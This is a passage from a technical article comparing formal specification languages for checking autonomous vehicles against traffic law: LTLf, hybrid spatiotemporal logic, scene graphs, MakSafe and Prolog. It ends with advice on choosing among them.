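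This check failed 126 times. The researchers traced the failures to a previously unknown bug, a missing absolute value in the controller. The software sent a message when a car sped up but not when it slowed down, which is when the car behind most needs the message. A separate monitor found 64 cases of braking harder than 3 metres per second squared, most of them in or just before the track's tighter curve, which the cars entered too fast.

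The bug is good evidence for checking recordings against written requirements, and binding made this requirement easy to state. The experiment provides less evidence about quantifiers, because the researchers wrote each monitor for a single vehicle and applied it to every vehicle. A motion-capture system also supplied very accurate positions, which a car on the road would not have.

### Space inside the formula

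In LTLf, the geometric meaning of a proposition such as *right* is defined in a program that a lawyer is unlikely to read. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, express position in the formula itself. They divide the road into a grid and evaluate each formula at a moment and a cell. The operators Front, Back, Left and Right move the evaluation to the neighbouring cell in that direction, and @ego moves it to the ego vehicle's cell. The temporal operators work on finite traces, as in LTLf.

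For the German rule on passing, the three propositions could become:

| Position of the ego vehicle | Formula |
|---|---|
| Behind a car in the next lane to the left | @ego Left ⟨Front⟩ *other* |
| Directly to its right | @ego Left *other* |
| In front of it | @ego Left ⟨Back⟩ *other* |

The angle brackets mean "somewhere in that direction". The positions are easy to understand, but they are only precise to the nearest cell. "Front" is a fixed direction on the grid, whichever way a vehicle is facing. This works on motorways, for which the logic is mainly intended. At a junction, "the vehicle on my right" is in a different grid direction for each approach, so the right-before-left rule would need several versions.

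The logic can also store a cell under a name. The formula @ego ↓*c* X @ego *c* means that the ego vehicle is in the same cell one step later, so an author can describe a stationary car without a speed threshold. Storing cells slows checking, and the time can grow with the square of the recording's length, whereas the LTLf table grows in proportion to the length.

Tulcan and colleagues use their logic to generate test cases by searching for traces that satisfy a formula. The number of candidates grows very quickly, and two vehicles on a 4 × 4 grid already have about 4.3 billion traces of up to four steps. If each vehicle can only stay where it is or move one cell forward, at most 21,760 remain. The fastest of their three search programs uses such limits. It handled larger versions of following, crossing, overtaking and platooning scenes than the simplest program, which reached the ten-minute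 limit. They did not test a driving system or check recorded traffic.

Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025), in *Abstract Scene Graphs*, let engineers draw a spatial requirement instead of writing it. The drawing shows the objects, their relations and conditions such as a minimum distance. A program looks for a matching part of the current scene graph and then checks the conditions. One example divides leaving a parking space into three phases:

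1. The car stands in the space.
2. It turns into the lane with at least 15 metres to the next vehicle coming from behind.
3. It drives along the lane.

Each drawing describes one moment, so a tester still needs a temporal formula to specify the order of the phases. LTLf could do this with one proposition per drawing.

The matching rule also has a flaw for safety requirements. A safe distance must hold for every vehicle behind, and the requirement is met when there is none, but the rule only checks that a suitable match exists. If one vehicle is 40 metres behind and another is 8 metres behind, the program can match the distant one and accept the scene. On an empty road, it finds no vehicle to match and reports a violation. Saxena and colleagues present the method as a research preview, without measured results. They note that finding a match is NP-complete, so all known algorithms can take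 exponential time in the worst case, which limits the method's use in a moving car.

In *MakSafe*, Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) check what could happen next rather than what happened. Their program calculates the stretch of road each vehicle will cover and branches wherever the ego vehicle can choose a lane. It does not sample time at regular intervals, whereas in a 2 Hz recording a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 7.5 metres between samples.

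In the MakSafe example, the ego vehicle approaches a fork at 5 metres per second, and the rule requires any collision to be more than two seconds away. The car in the left lane is equally fast, so the gap stays constant and that lane is safe. In the right lane, a car is 5.5 metres ahead at 2 metres per second. The gap would close in about 1.8 seconds, which violates the rule. An LTLf monitor would evaluate only the lane the car actually took. MakSafe could therefore help a tester find out whether a car that broke a rule had a lawful alternative.

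A check took about 23 to 61 microseconds with 10 to 50 surrounding vehicles. This speed depends on simple forecasts, in which other vehicles keep a constant acceleration and do not react to the ego vehicle. The program does not model curved roads. Its two published rules cover identifying the vehicle in front and time to collision, so they do not show whether Labzhaniia and colleagues' method suits rules about order of arrival.

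### Exceptions and legal argument

Prolog programs consist of facts and "if" rules, from which the software draws conclusions. The 20 court-derived rules that Zin and colleagues translated show why this suits law. A driver must not cross a solid white line, but may cross one that marks the edge of the carriageway, though not to park on the verge beyond a left-hand edge line. In simplified form:

```
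prohibited(cross(D,L)) :- solid_white(L), \+ permitted(cross(D,L)).
permitted(cross(D,L))  :- edge_line(L), \+ parks_on_left_verge(D,L).
```

Here `:-` means "if" and `\+` means "cannot be shown". If a court recognises another exception, a Prolog author adds a line of code without changing the prohibition, whereas an LTLf author has to edit the precondition. However, Prolog treats a missing fact as false, so if perception software fails to identify a line as an edge line, the program applies the prohibition.

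Zin and colleagues also label conclusions as obligations, prohibitions or permissions. These labels would help avoid the mistake in LawBreaker's formula for green lights, which turned permission to go into a duty. Under another of the 20 rules, crossing a solid line does not in itself violate the ban on overtaking in section 5 of the StVO. That rule concerns which offence a driver has committed, which an LTLf formula that is only true or false cannot express.

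Prolog lacks temporal operators, so Zin and colleagues suggest adding the event calculus, a method for reasoning about how events start and end conditions. In the school bus example, the duty to wait starts when the car stops with the signals on and lasts until an event ends it. The program reports a violation if the car moves while the duty is in force. This works, but whoever writes the rule has to build by hand what U or W already provides. It would be simpler to use Prolog to determine which rules and exceptions apply, and an LTLf monitor to check the order of events.

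### Choosing a language

Plain LTLf is enough for a rule that depends only on the order of a few events, such as stopping before a line. For other rules, a tester can ask five questions:

- Does the rule need seconds? MTL keeps the limit readable when the sampling rate changes. For a single short limit, converting seconds to samples may be less work than changing tools.
- Does it need identity? SceneFlow can follow particular vehicles through a rule that applies to all of them. A rule that contains "there is some vehicle" or compares a speed with an earlier one calls for a first-order logic, with binding for the stored speed.
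- Does it need geometry? A spatial logic helps if people must review the meaning of "beside" or "ahead". If they already agree on it, a tested proposition is simpler.
- Does it need exceptions? A few fit into an LTLf precondition, but a long or changing list is easier to maintain in Prolog.
- Does it need a margin? STL provides one, which matters mainly when a program searches for new tests.

Some rules combine metric, first-order and spatial requirements. The right-before-left rule, for example, involves two particular vehicles, the layout of the junction and a safe gap in seconds. Maierhofer and colleagues expressed only the timing and the main logical structure in MTL, defined the geometry in separate predicates, and checked the rule for each of the other vehicles.
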